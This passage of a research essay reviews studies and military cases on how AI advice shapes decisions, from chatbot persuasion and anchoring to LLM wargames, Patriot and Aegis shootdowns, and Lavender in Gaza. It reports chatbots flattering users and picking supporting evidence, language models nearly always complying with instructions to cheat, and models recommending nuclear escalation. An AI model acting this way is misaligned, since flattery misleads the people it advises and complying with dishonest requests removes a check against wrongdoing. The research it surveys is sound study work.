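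The puzzle was abstract and had no real stakes, and an analyst usually has other sources and a supervisor who may doubt her. But her problem has the same structure, because an exercise and an attack share many signs, and she too has told the chatbot what she expects to find. She still wants to give an accurate warning, but the chatbot changes her belief, which changes what she recommends.

### Small biases that grow with repetition

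A system can pass on a bias without any conversation. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained an algorithm on these answers, and it labelled 65 per cent of new sets "more sad". People's answers were inconsistent, and an algorithm that cannot predict each answer well can be right more often by favouring the more common one. When the researchers trained the same algorithm on accurate labels with an equally small bias, it did not exaggerate the bias.

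New participants judged each set, saw the algorithm's answer and could then change their own. Before they saw any of the algorithm's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While they worked with it, that share rose to 56.3 per cent on average and 61.4 per cent by the end. These figures count only the answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias and were applying it themselves.

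People who worked with human partners did not drift in this way, partly because their partners had not exaggerated the original bias. Participants who believed the algorithm was a person still drifted, but less. Working with an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement.

An air force might train recognition software on its analysts' past labels. If the analysts had labelled faint tracks "hostile" slightly too often, the software could exaggerate that bias, and new analysts could learn it from the software. A commander who compared the analysts' first impressions with the software's labels would then find that they agreed more and more, and might take this as a sign that both were right.

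### Advice that did not move people

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people trusted the chatbot far more than they trusted human advisers but donated about the same amount. People also found the chatbot's advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing. The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for a human adviser, and gave more facts and reasons. In 87 per cent of conversations it affirmed what people planned to do, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent.

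This agreeableness may explain why donations did not change. When the researchers gave the model the decision outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations it suggested giving much less on average, close to what the human advisers suggested. The model seems to have adapted to the person it was talking to. People in both advice groups had also named a sum before the conversation, and that sum strongly predicted their final decision.

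The evidence that talking to the chatbot had no effect on generosity, compared with getting no advice, was weak. The data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot made no difference as if it made one. The evidence that human and AI advice had the same effect was stronger, at about five to one.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers stronger evidence against the fear that chatbots push people to extremes. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much to give a stranger or how much tax somebody owed. Most involved real money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

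The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people slightly more accurate in decisions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned from the chatbot while allowing for its tendency to agree. The analyst at the border could do the same. Suppose she knows that her chatbot picks supporting details 80 per cent of the time if an attack is coming and 60 per cent of the time if it is an exercise. A supporting detail then raises the odds of an attack by only a third, while an opposing one halves them. Six supporting details and four opposing ones would lower her estimate from 20 to about 8 per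 cent, even though most of them supported her view. She would learn nothing only if the chatbot were equally likely to pick supporting details in either case.

### Why the results differ

The AI's instructions probably matter most. Maier's chatbot was told to advise people, and it accommodated them. In another of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to raise money for Save the Children from people who could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The model raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Both studies measured real donations, so a gap between what people say and what they do can't fully explain the difference.

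The stakes may also have contributed, since giving up part of £1 is easier than giving up part of £97, though Maier's participants had only a chance of winning the larger sum. None of these experiments varied the stakes enough to settle the question. Signing a petition also has low stakes, and people might resist more if the choice could end their career.

Studies of sycophancy seem to conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an ordinarily agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Both results can be true if a sycophantic adviser is better than none and a franker one would be better still. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested an extra-sycophantic chatbot, which brought people together less than the ordinary one but did not leave them further apart than people who decided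 alone.

Prior commitment could help explain why the writing assistant shifted opinions but Maier's chatbot did not shift donations. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before they wrote, because doing so might have made them stick to their answers, while Maier's participants had already named a sum. But people in the political persuasion experiments also gave their opinions first and still changed them. Commitment may slow a change of mind without preventing it, particularly when the AI is trying to persuade them.

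An AI's influence can weaken or grow over time. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the opinion change produced by GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later comparison with debaters and other human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. People in these experiments had only brief contact with a persuasive AI, whereas Glickman and Sharot's participants made hundreds of judgements alongside the algorithm and grew more biased as they did so. An officer who consults the same assistant every day might be influenced again before the earlier effect has faded, but none of these experiments followed people through months of daily use.

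### What may carry over to officials

Direct evidence about officials is limited. None of these experiments tested serving officers, intelligence analysts or ministers, and most used paid online participants. An official has usually thought about her subject for years, and colleagues will question her conclusions. She may also have defended a position in public, which could make her harder to persuade, or more grateful for a chatbot that agrees with her.

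The analyst's problem at the border is the most likely to carry over. It arises from how the chatbot selects evidence, so even a clever, well-trained user will make the same mistake if they take that evidence for a fair sample. The effect of many rapid claims probably carries over too, at least on subjects an official does not know well. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, only slightly smaller than the 7.0 points among those who knew less. Glickman and Sharot's result may apply to analysts who sort large numbers of ambiguous images, since their work is similar to the participants' task and lasts much longer.

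The size of the effects on petitions and small donations is a poor guide to how large the effects would be on decisions about war or arrest. Still, those experiments suggest that a chatbot is more likely to get an official to act on a proposal if she already agrees with it. There is less reason to expect one short conversation to change what she wants for her country, since hardly any of this research measured goals separately from beliefs and choices.

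Experience with chatbots may give officials some protection. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less, perhaps because they knew better how much to discount its agreement. But that knowledge can go out of date. If an update made the analyst's chatbot more agreeable, she would keep applying the old discount and give its support too much weight.

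## How AI recommendations change decisions about using force

A commander deciding whether to attack usually chooses from a short list of options that staff have prepared. If software drafts the list, it can influence the decision without recommending anything, because the commander is unlikely to choose an option that the list omits.

### Menus, defaults and first estimates

Suppose an unidentified speedboat is heading for a patrol ship, and the ship's software offers the captain a machine gun, a missile or a helicopter strike. Any of these would stop the boat, so he sees nothing wrong with the list. He picks the machine gun as the least destructive and never considers a warning shot. In Skitka's experiment, students also missed many of the events that their aid did not announce. But a captain who has practised firing warning shots may think of one without help, so the experiment is only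 indirect evidence that he would overlook an option the software left out.

A menu can also have a default, which takes effect if nobody objects. In a 2003 study, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a new state and having to decide whether to be organ donors. When the state counted everyone as a donor unless they refused, 82 per cent stayed donors. When people had to volunteer, 42 per cent did so, and when there was no default, 79 per cent chose to donate. Software that prepares an attack and proceeds unless an officer stops it could shift decisions in the same way. The shift might be smaller, because an officer would think harder about an attack than about a hypothetical organ donation, or larger, if she had only seconds to object.

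The first number people see can pull their own estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. In an example from Collins (2025), *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, people who are asked whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 45 when he died then guess a lower age than people who are asked the same question with 75. Unlike the number in that question, an estimate from good software contains relevant information, so an officer who moves towards it may be acting sensibly.

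In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in view. The second time, they gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and its relative weight rose when they had little time. They did better overall with the AI, but in about 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct judgement because of a wrong AI estimate.

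Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a moderate anchoring effect, but giving independent advice about half the weight is usually right, so the experts may have been close to the right balance. Giving the AI's advice more weight under time pressure could also be reasonable, because hurried experts made worse estimates on their own. But when the advice was misleading, hurried experts ended up further from the truth than unhurried ones.

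The same balance could be dangerous in planning a strike. Suppose a commander's orders forbid any strike that he expects to kill more than 15 civilians. He would have estimated 20 deaths on his own, but the software estimates 4. If he gives the two figures equal weight, he gets 12 and approves the strike. That is the right answer only if the software has about as much information as he does about who is in the building.

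Whether people make their own estimate before seeing an AI's also seems to matter. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias*, people rated companies' credit and then saw an AI's advice. Their initial estimates still strongly anchored their judgment, even when the advice was very different. A commander who works out his own figure first may therefore be less influenced by an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

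### Cheap predictions and human judgement

Software can estimate deaths, but its estimate does not determine how many deaths a target is worth. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) base their argument about the future of war on this distinction between prediction and judgement. According to Georgia Tech's summary, a decision has four parts: data about the situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about how best to act given one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning has made prediction much easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, much as cheap printers increase the demand for ink.

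For example, the crew at the radar post described earlier could not work out from radar data alone how to weigh missing an attacker against shooting down a harmless aircraft. A force that receives a thousand predictions a day must make that judgment a thousand times or agree on a rule in advance.

The supply of good judgement does not necessarily grow when its value does. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that good data and clear judgement may be scarce in war, and they expect uncertainty, organisational friction and constant controversy as a result. Some of the judgement may also be hidden in the software. An engineer who decides how readily it raises an alarm has to assume how harmful misses are relative to false alarms. A crew who fire at every alarm adopt that assumption, perhaps without knowing what it was.

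The four-part division fits radar software better than it fits a language model. An officer can ask a language model what to do, and its answer will combine a prediction about the enemy with a judgement about which risks are worth taking.

### What language models recommend

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of language models with those of 214 national security experts. The experts played a game in 48 teams, advising an American president on a crisis near Taiwan involving an American aircraft carrier group and many small vessels of China's maritime militia. They first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then chose what to do after learning that it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately by writing out the discussion and decisions of imaginary teams.

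The game allowed 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts may overstate the similarity, because 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences. Where the models differed from the experts, they were sometimes less aggressive. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically.

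The simulated discussions were poor substitutes for real ones because the players agreed far too easily, and describing them as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. A minister who asked such a model to act out a cabinet debate would probably not hear the objections a real cabinet would raise.

Instructions could also have surprising effects. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, to limit damage to the carrier group and to avoid escalation. When the researchers added these priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese vessels more often. An official who expected the third priority to restrain the model would have been wrong, possibly because the model gave the most weight to the first.

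In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only that model.

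No model made a concession or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and the models showed little sign of a taboo against nuclear weapons, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 was often passive in games with no time limit and lost every such game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent of the time and was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack to avoid defeat.

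Payne's design may have encouraged this. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, whereas in a real crisis both sides can gain by backing down. Each model also faced another model that did not yield. No human teams played the game for comparison, so it is unclear whether people in the same position would have made concessions or fought on just as stubbornly.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing advice. They asked eight models what a named country should do in each of 76 crises, with five options that ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend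 no escalation. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Such differences between countries may be strategically reasonable, since the questions have no correct answers.

The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, reordering the options each time, it gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the questions on escalation. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but one who wants support for a threat and asks up to ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting it. She could then show her commander that recommendation without mentioning the other answers.

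### Making the advice less aggressive

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested changes that an officer with no technical training could make. In their simulation, a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 days. Each action received a score from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each change.

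| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model would negotiate 60 per cent of the time and attack 40 per cent of the time. If the setting applied directly to that choice, lowering it to 0.5 would change the split to about 69 and 31. Lowering it almost to zero would make the model negotiate nearly every time, or attack nearly every time if it had initially been more likely to attack. A low temperature therefore makes a model more predictable, but it reduces escalation only if the model's most likely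 choice is a moderate one.

Elbaum and Panter's results support the conclusion that some escalation comes from how people set up and instruct a model, but not their broader claim that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one model, chosen partly because it had little safety training. The conflict still worsened over the 14 days, though less than before. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score could sometimes mean that a country gave way when it should have stood firm. And if fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much more cautious, a few badly chosen words might make it more aggressive.

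### Whether people would follow such advice

These experiments tested models, so they do not show that a commander would accept a model's recommendations. A commander might immediately reject a suggested nuclear threat but still be influenced by the model's milder suggestions. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how advice can affect a choice between lives. It studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21.

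The cadets then considered a fictional war in which they had to choose whose lives to sacrifice, with five options ranging from all the soldiers and no civilians to all the civilians and no soldiers. After they had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the 62 cadets, 30 changed their answers, including 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 changed their answers again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answers.

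The robot was therefore about as influential as the human adviser, just as computer and human labels had similar influence in Howard's experiment on faces. But every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again. The second change suggests that the first recommendation did not alter most cadets' values for long. Each recommendation seems to have drawn their attention to a different consideration. An officer who receives only one recommendation before a strike may have nothing to remind her of the other considerations.

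### Feeling responsible

A person who acts on a recommendation may also feel less responsible for the result. The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Psychologists can measure it by asking people directly or by having them estimate the time between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when the action was voluntary. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues introduced a new test of how autonomous systems affect agency and moral decisions. In a later chapter, *The Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), they argue that such research is essential now that AI supports decisions in medicine and defence.

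*Split-Second Decisions* reports an experiment in which military cadets and officers acted as drone operators and decided whether to bomb a position. They worked with and without an AI system, under high or low time pressure. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong, and participants sometimes made morally questionable decisions by following them. Participants also felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under high time pressure, though they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its recommendations were wrong.

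Time pressure further reduced participants' sense of responsibility but did not make them follow wrong advice more often. This gives some reason to doubt that people followed bad advice because they felt less responsible. An officer may accept a wrong recommendation because she believes it, even if she feels fully responsible for the decision, and feeling less responsible may not make her decide less carefully.

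People may behave worse when they can tell a machine what they want without spelling out how to get it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die in private and report the number. Higher reported numbers earned them more, up to six cents a roll. Some people reported their own rolls, while others had a machine do it and instructed it in one of three ways.

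| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person | About 95% |
| A machine, following explicit rules from the person | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data that the person chose | About 50% |
| A machine, with a goal the person set on a dial | About 15% |

The dial ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues think people cheated more with the dial because they never had to tell the machine to lie. The 15 per cent figure may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have chosen it about 14 per cent of the time. But random settings cannot explain why honesty also fell when people had to write explicit rules.

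A commander faces a similar temptation if he can set targeting software to "maximise enemy losses" and let it select which people to put at risk. He might accept a target list that includes a crowded building he would never have ordered an attack on himself. But cheating for a few cents is very different from killing, and the machine in the experiment carried out the act itself, whereas an officer using a decision-support system still has to approve each strike. The effect also depended on how people gave their instructions. When they wrote to a machine in ordinary language, about a quarter asked it to cheat, and there was no clear evidence that they asked this of machines more than of other people.

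About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions, while GPT-4 and three other language models nearly always complied with those requests. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Armed forces rely partly on subordinates who will refuse an unlawful order. If software replaces some of those subordinates, a commander may meet less resistance even if his own intentions have not changed.

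### Labels that made little difference

An Australian study found that AI affected lethal decisions less than either its supporters or its critics might expect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger who appeared. They had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others. Some clips had labels like those real recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

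Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on how often cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets relied on what they saw themselves. The researchers had told cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. The estimates were imprecise enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

In one of the two settings, the cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, the cadets were right about 93 per cent of the time with the rifle and 29 per cent with the camera, even in the sharper video, which would mean they shot most of the people with cameras. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes, so the cadets seem to have relied on the labels too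 little. In the other setting, they were right about 95 per cent of the time in the sharper video, which left little for the labels to improve.

The Australian cadets ignored wrong labels, while the drone operators in *Split-Second Decisions* sometimes followed wrong advice. One possible reason is that the labels only described what was on the screen, leaving the cadets to decide what to do, whereas the drone operators received a suggestion about the decision itself. The warning about errors may also explain the difference, and neither experiment can separate the two explanations.

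### When there are many more targets

All of these experiments concern how a person decides on one target at a time, but decision-support systems also change how many targets are found. Shereshevsky and his fellow lawyer Yuval Shany argue that this could make wars much more destructive even if every strike is lawful. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone, as the law allows, sometimes because they could not find or attack them all. Shereshevsky gives the example of analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day, which would be 18,250 in a year.

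He and Shany use the term "principle of restraint" for the habit of doing less than the law allows. Commanders with few targets cannot come near the legal limit, but when a system supplies a new list every morning, practice can move towards that limit without anyone deciding to fight more harshly. Commanders may also start to ask why they should leave a target alone instead of why they should attack it. Suppose each strike kills one civilian and the military advantage is large enough to make that lawful. Increasing the number of strikes from 100 to 18,250 would increase civilian deaths from 100 to 18,250, though a lawyer who examined each strike separately might find nothing to object to.

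The lawyer should eventually object, because the advantage of killing one more ordinary fighter may shrink as a force destroys more of the enemy. A strike that was proportionate in the first month may be excessive in the tenth. The law can restrain a long campaign this way only if people reassess the advantage of each strike instead of reusing an old figure.

Reluctance to approve a machine's targets, like that of the Israeli personnel, would do little to offset such an increase. If officers approved 95 of the analysts' 100 targets but only half of the machine's 18,250, they would still approve about 96 times as many strikes with the machine.

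Shereshevsky says that the argument about restraint is theoretical. One of its assumptions is that the extra targets are lawful. If one target in ten is a mistake, reviewers must catch 10 mistakes a year among the analysts' targets and 1,825 among the machine's. The same number of reviewers would have less than one per cent as much time for each of the machine's targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that attacks at such speed and scale can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and argues that a force cannot excuse poor checks by pointing to time pressure it created. Unlawful strikes may therefore become more common along with lawful ones.

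The argument also assumes that a shortage of targets was limiting the force's strikes. An air force with enough bombs for 200 strikes can't carry out 18,250, however long its list. It could even use the longer list to do less harm, by choosing the 200 targets that matter most and where strikes would endanger the fewest civilians. Whether it does depends on its orders and its commanders. Shereshevsky worries most about wars between bitter enemies, where moral and practical reasons for holding back are already weak.

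Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on AI recommendations. The law could presume that a strike is unlawful if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value target" would be hard to define, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

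In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) also oppose autonomous weapons, even ones that follow the rules of war better than people do. A weapon that attacks whenever the law allows would make no legal mistakes, but it would attack people whom a soldier might have spared.

It remains unclear how much restraint people would show without the software. Shereshevsky leaves open whether states fighting a bitter urban war without it would destroy much less, or would attack as many targets as their analysts could find.

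## What reliance has looked like in military operations

An air-defence analyst's superiors choose her software, the mode it starts in and how long she can spend on each track, sometimes years before she arrives. Their choices may determine how much she relies on the system before she has any opinion of it. Most experiments leave out these choices because they test one person with one machine. Inquiries and press reports about real operations include them, but this evidence is much messier, since several things usually went wrong at once and much of the record is secret or disputed.

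### How organisations make reliance routine

Doctrine is the armed forces' written guidance on how to fight. If it tells missile crews to keep a system in automatic mode, a crew member who distrusts the system has to go against doctrine to act on her doubts. She will have to explain herself if she does so and is wrong, whereas she has an excuse if she follows doctrine and the machine is wrong. A default setting has a similar effect, and after a year or two the crew may forget that someone chose it.

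British targeting doctrine also allows for doubt by having a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser consider whether it should go ahead (Summers, 2026). In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers argues that armed forces designed such oversight for decisions made at human speed and cannot keep it in its present form if AI sets the pace.

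Quotas push staff further down a machine's list than its accuracy justifies. Suppose software ranks possible targets by confidence score, and 95 of the first hundred are genuine but only 70 of the second hundred are. Staff who stop after the first hundred will pass on 5 mistakes, but if their commander demands two hundred targets, they will pass on 35. An audit of only the first hundred would still find the list 95 per cent accurate.

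A force can create this pressure without setting a formal quota. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, who believes armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

People also come to trust AI because their leaders and colleagues do. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. A memo announcing it promised to give three million personnel access to leading models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Such a promise isn't evidence that anybody has tested the models for a particular officer's job, though she might reasonably infer that somebody has.

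Colleagues' opinions can mislead an analyst because they often share a source. In the Beta model described earlier, an analyst who starts with a = 4 and b = 1 and sees ten successes reaches a trust of 0.93. Suppose instead that five colleagues watched the same ten successes at one demonstration and each told her about them. If she counts these as fifty separate successes, her trust rises only slightly higher, to 0.98, but a first failure with a weight of 5 then lowers it to 0.90 instead of 0.70. Trust formed this way is hard to reduce because she thinks she has far more evidence than she does.

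A whole organisation can hold on to such trust despite strong evidence against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a civilian example. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local post offices. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was faulty.

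Doubts also tend to disappear as a report moves upwards. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a chatbot has read a cargo list correctly and, if it has, an 80 per cent chance that the listed parts are for weapons. Her reasoning then has a 56 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.8) of holding. She writes that the cargo "probably" includes weapons parts. The next officer has only one line on a slide for this and leaves out "probably". Without anyone having lied to him, the commander then treats the claim as a fact in his plans.

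### Ground controllers and drones

Organisations can also make distrust routine. *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2019) surveyed American ground controllers, who direct air strikes near friendly troops. They generally preferred crewed aircraft to uncrewed ones, especially when friendly troops were in danger close to the enemy. They had more confidence in a pilot who was physically above the battle.

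This is weak evidence about trust in AI, because people flew the uncrewed aircraft remotely. The controllers were comparing two human pilots, one overhead and one at a distant base. Their preference for crewed aircraft is not necessarily a bias either, since a crewed jet may carry more weapons or arrive sooner. But the finding shows that soldiers care about more than a system's technical performance, and that a person's distance from danger can affect how much others trust them.

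The preference could also go uncorrected, because a controller who always asks for a crewed aircraft when troops are under fire will never see how well a drone would have done. If he trains the next controller, he will pass on his preference with no more evidence than he started with.

### Two air-defence systems

Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's Aegis system. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. In both, the crew can identify each tracked object themselves or let the system do it. The system can then recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire automatically unless a person stops it. The technology is similar, but the two services have used it very differently.

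Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, mainly because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics found that crew training emphasised repetitive drills over judgement. Patriot also had a high reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, and crews learned to react quickly and trust it without question. But in 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of Patriot's engagements in that war.

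The Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system, so the incident isn't evidence that the crew trusted their own equipment. In the other two, the system misidentified friendly aircraft, and Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of these incidents, and a person confirmed the wrong identification before it fired.

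The confirmation makes this the clearest military case of automation bias as an error of commission. The crews weren't necessarily careless, because people who think a missile is coming towards them, and have perhaps a minute to act, may be right to fire on fairly weak evidence. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a series of human and machine failures, including the system's operating philosophy, displays and software. The crews' trust in the system, which the Army had encouraged for years, was one of several causes.

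The Navy gave its sailors more of the work. On an Aegis ship, several qualified people helped identify a track, and they could do so even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment used to request an aircraft's identification might be faulty.

The USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, was already fighting Iranian boats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Its crew had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing after take-off, but crew members reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

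The crew may have disbelieved Aegis, or they may have misread it. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without knowing it. The ship's large displays didn't show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive figures on a small screen to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain relied on what his crew called out, so he may have trusted Aegis completely and still acted on the wrong information.

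Defaults also remain when people do the identifying. Under the 1991 manual, sailors had to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not give the correct reply. A sailor who distrusts the equipment and follows that rule will sometimes fire on a friendly aircraft, so doubting a machine isn't always the cautious choice. The manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned.

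Three shootdowns are too few to prove that doctrine made the difference, although they fit each service's habits. Army crews accepted wrong identifications, and a Navy crew set aside correct data. Patriot and Aegis crews also differ in size and in what they defend, and both services have used their systems successfully for decades. The case for blaming doctrine is stronger for Patriot, because an official review criticised the way the Army operated it. For the Vincennes, stress and a poor display would be enough to explain the mistake.

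### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender helped the Israeli military decide whom to look for, whereas the two air-defence systems helped crews respond to something already in the sky. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked about 37,000 as suspected militants.

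According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. Commanders then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that the magazine described these personnel as a "rubber stamp".

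If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours. Spending longer on each name would have helped only if officers used the time to look at different evidence. Checking that the target is a man catches a mistake only if the system has marked a woman, so it would miss a man the system had confused with someone else.

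The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

The military and the officers agree that the system existed and that its output went through people before a strike, but they disagree about what the output meant and how much those people did. The military's statement describes what analysts were required to do, while the officers described what they say happened, so both could be partly true if busy units did less than the rules required. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but they are anonymous, and no public inquiry has compared them with records of individual strikes.

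If the officers are right, much of what happened resulted from decisions about procedure, and "automation bias" is a misleading description of it. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on a target because her commander has approved the list may still have serious doubts about it. The officers also described pressure to produce more targets, and said that their units accepted people with lower scores on days with too few. Experiments in which Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when a machine recommended them do not contradict this, because the participants were under no pressure to produce more targets.

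### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, 120 of them children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports at least 165 deaths, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports more than 170. All three report that most of the dead were children.

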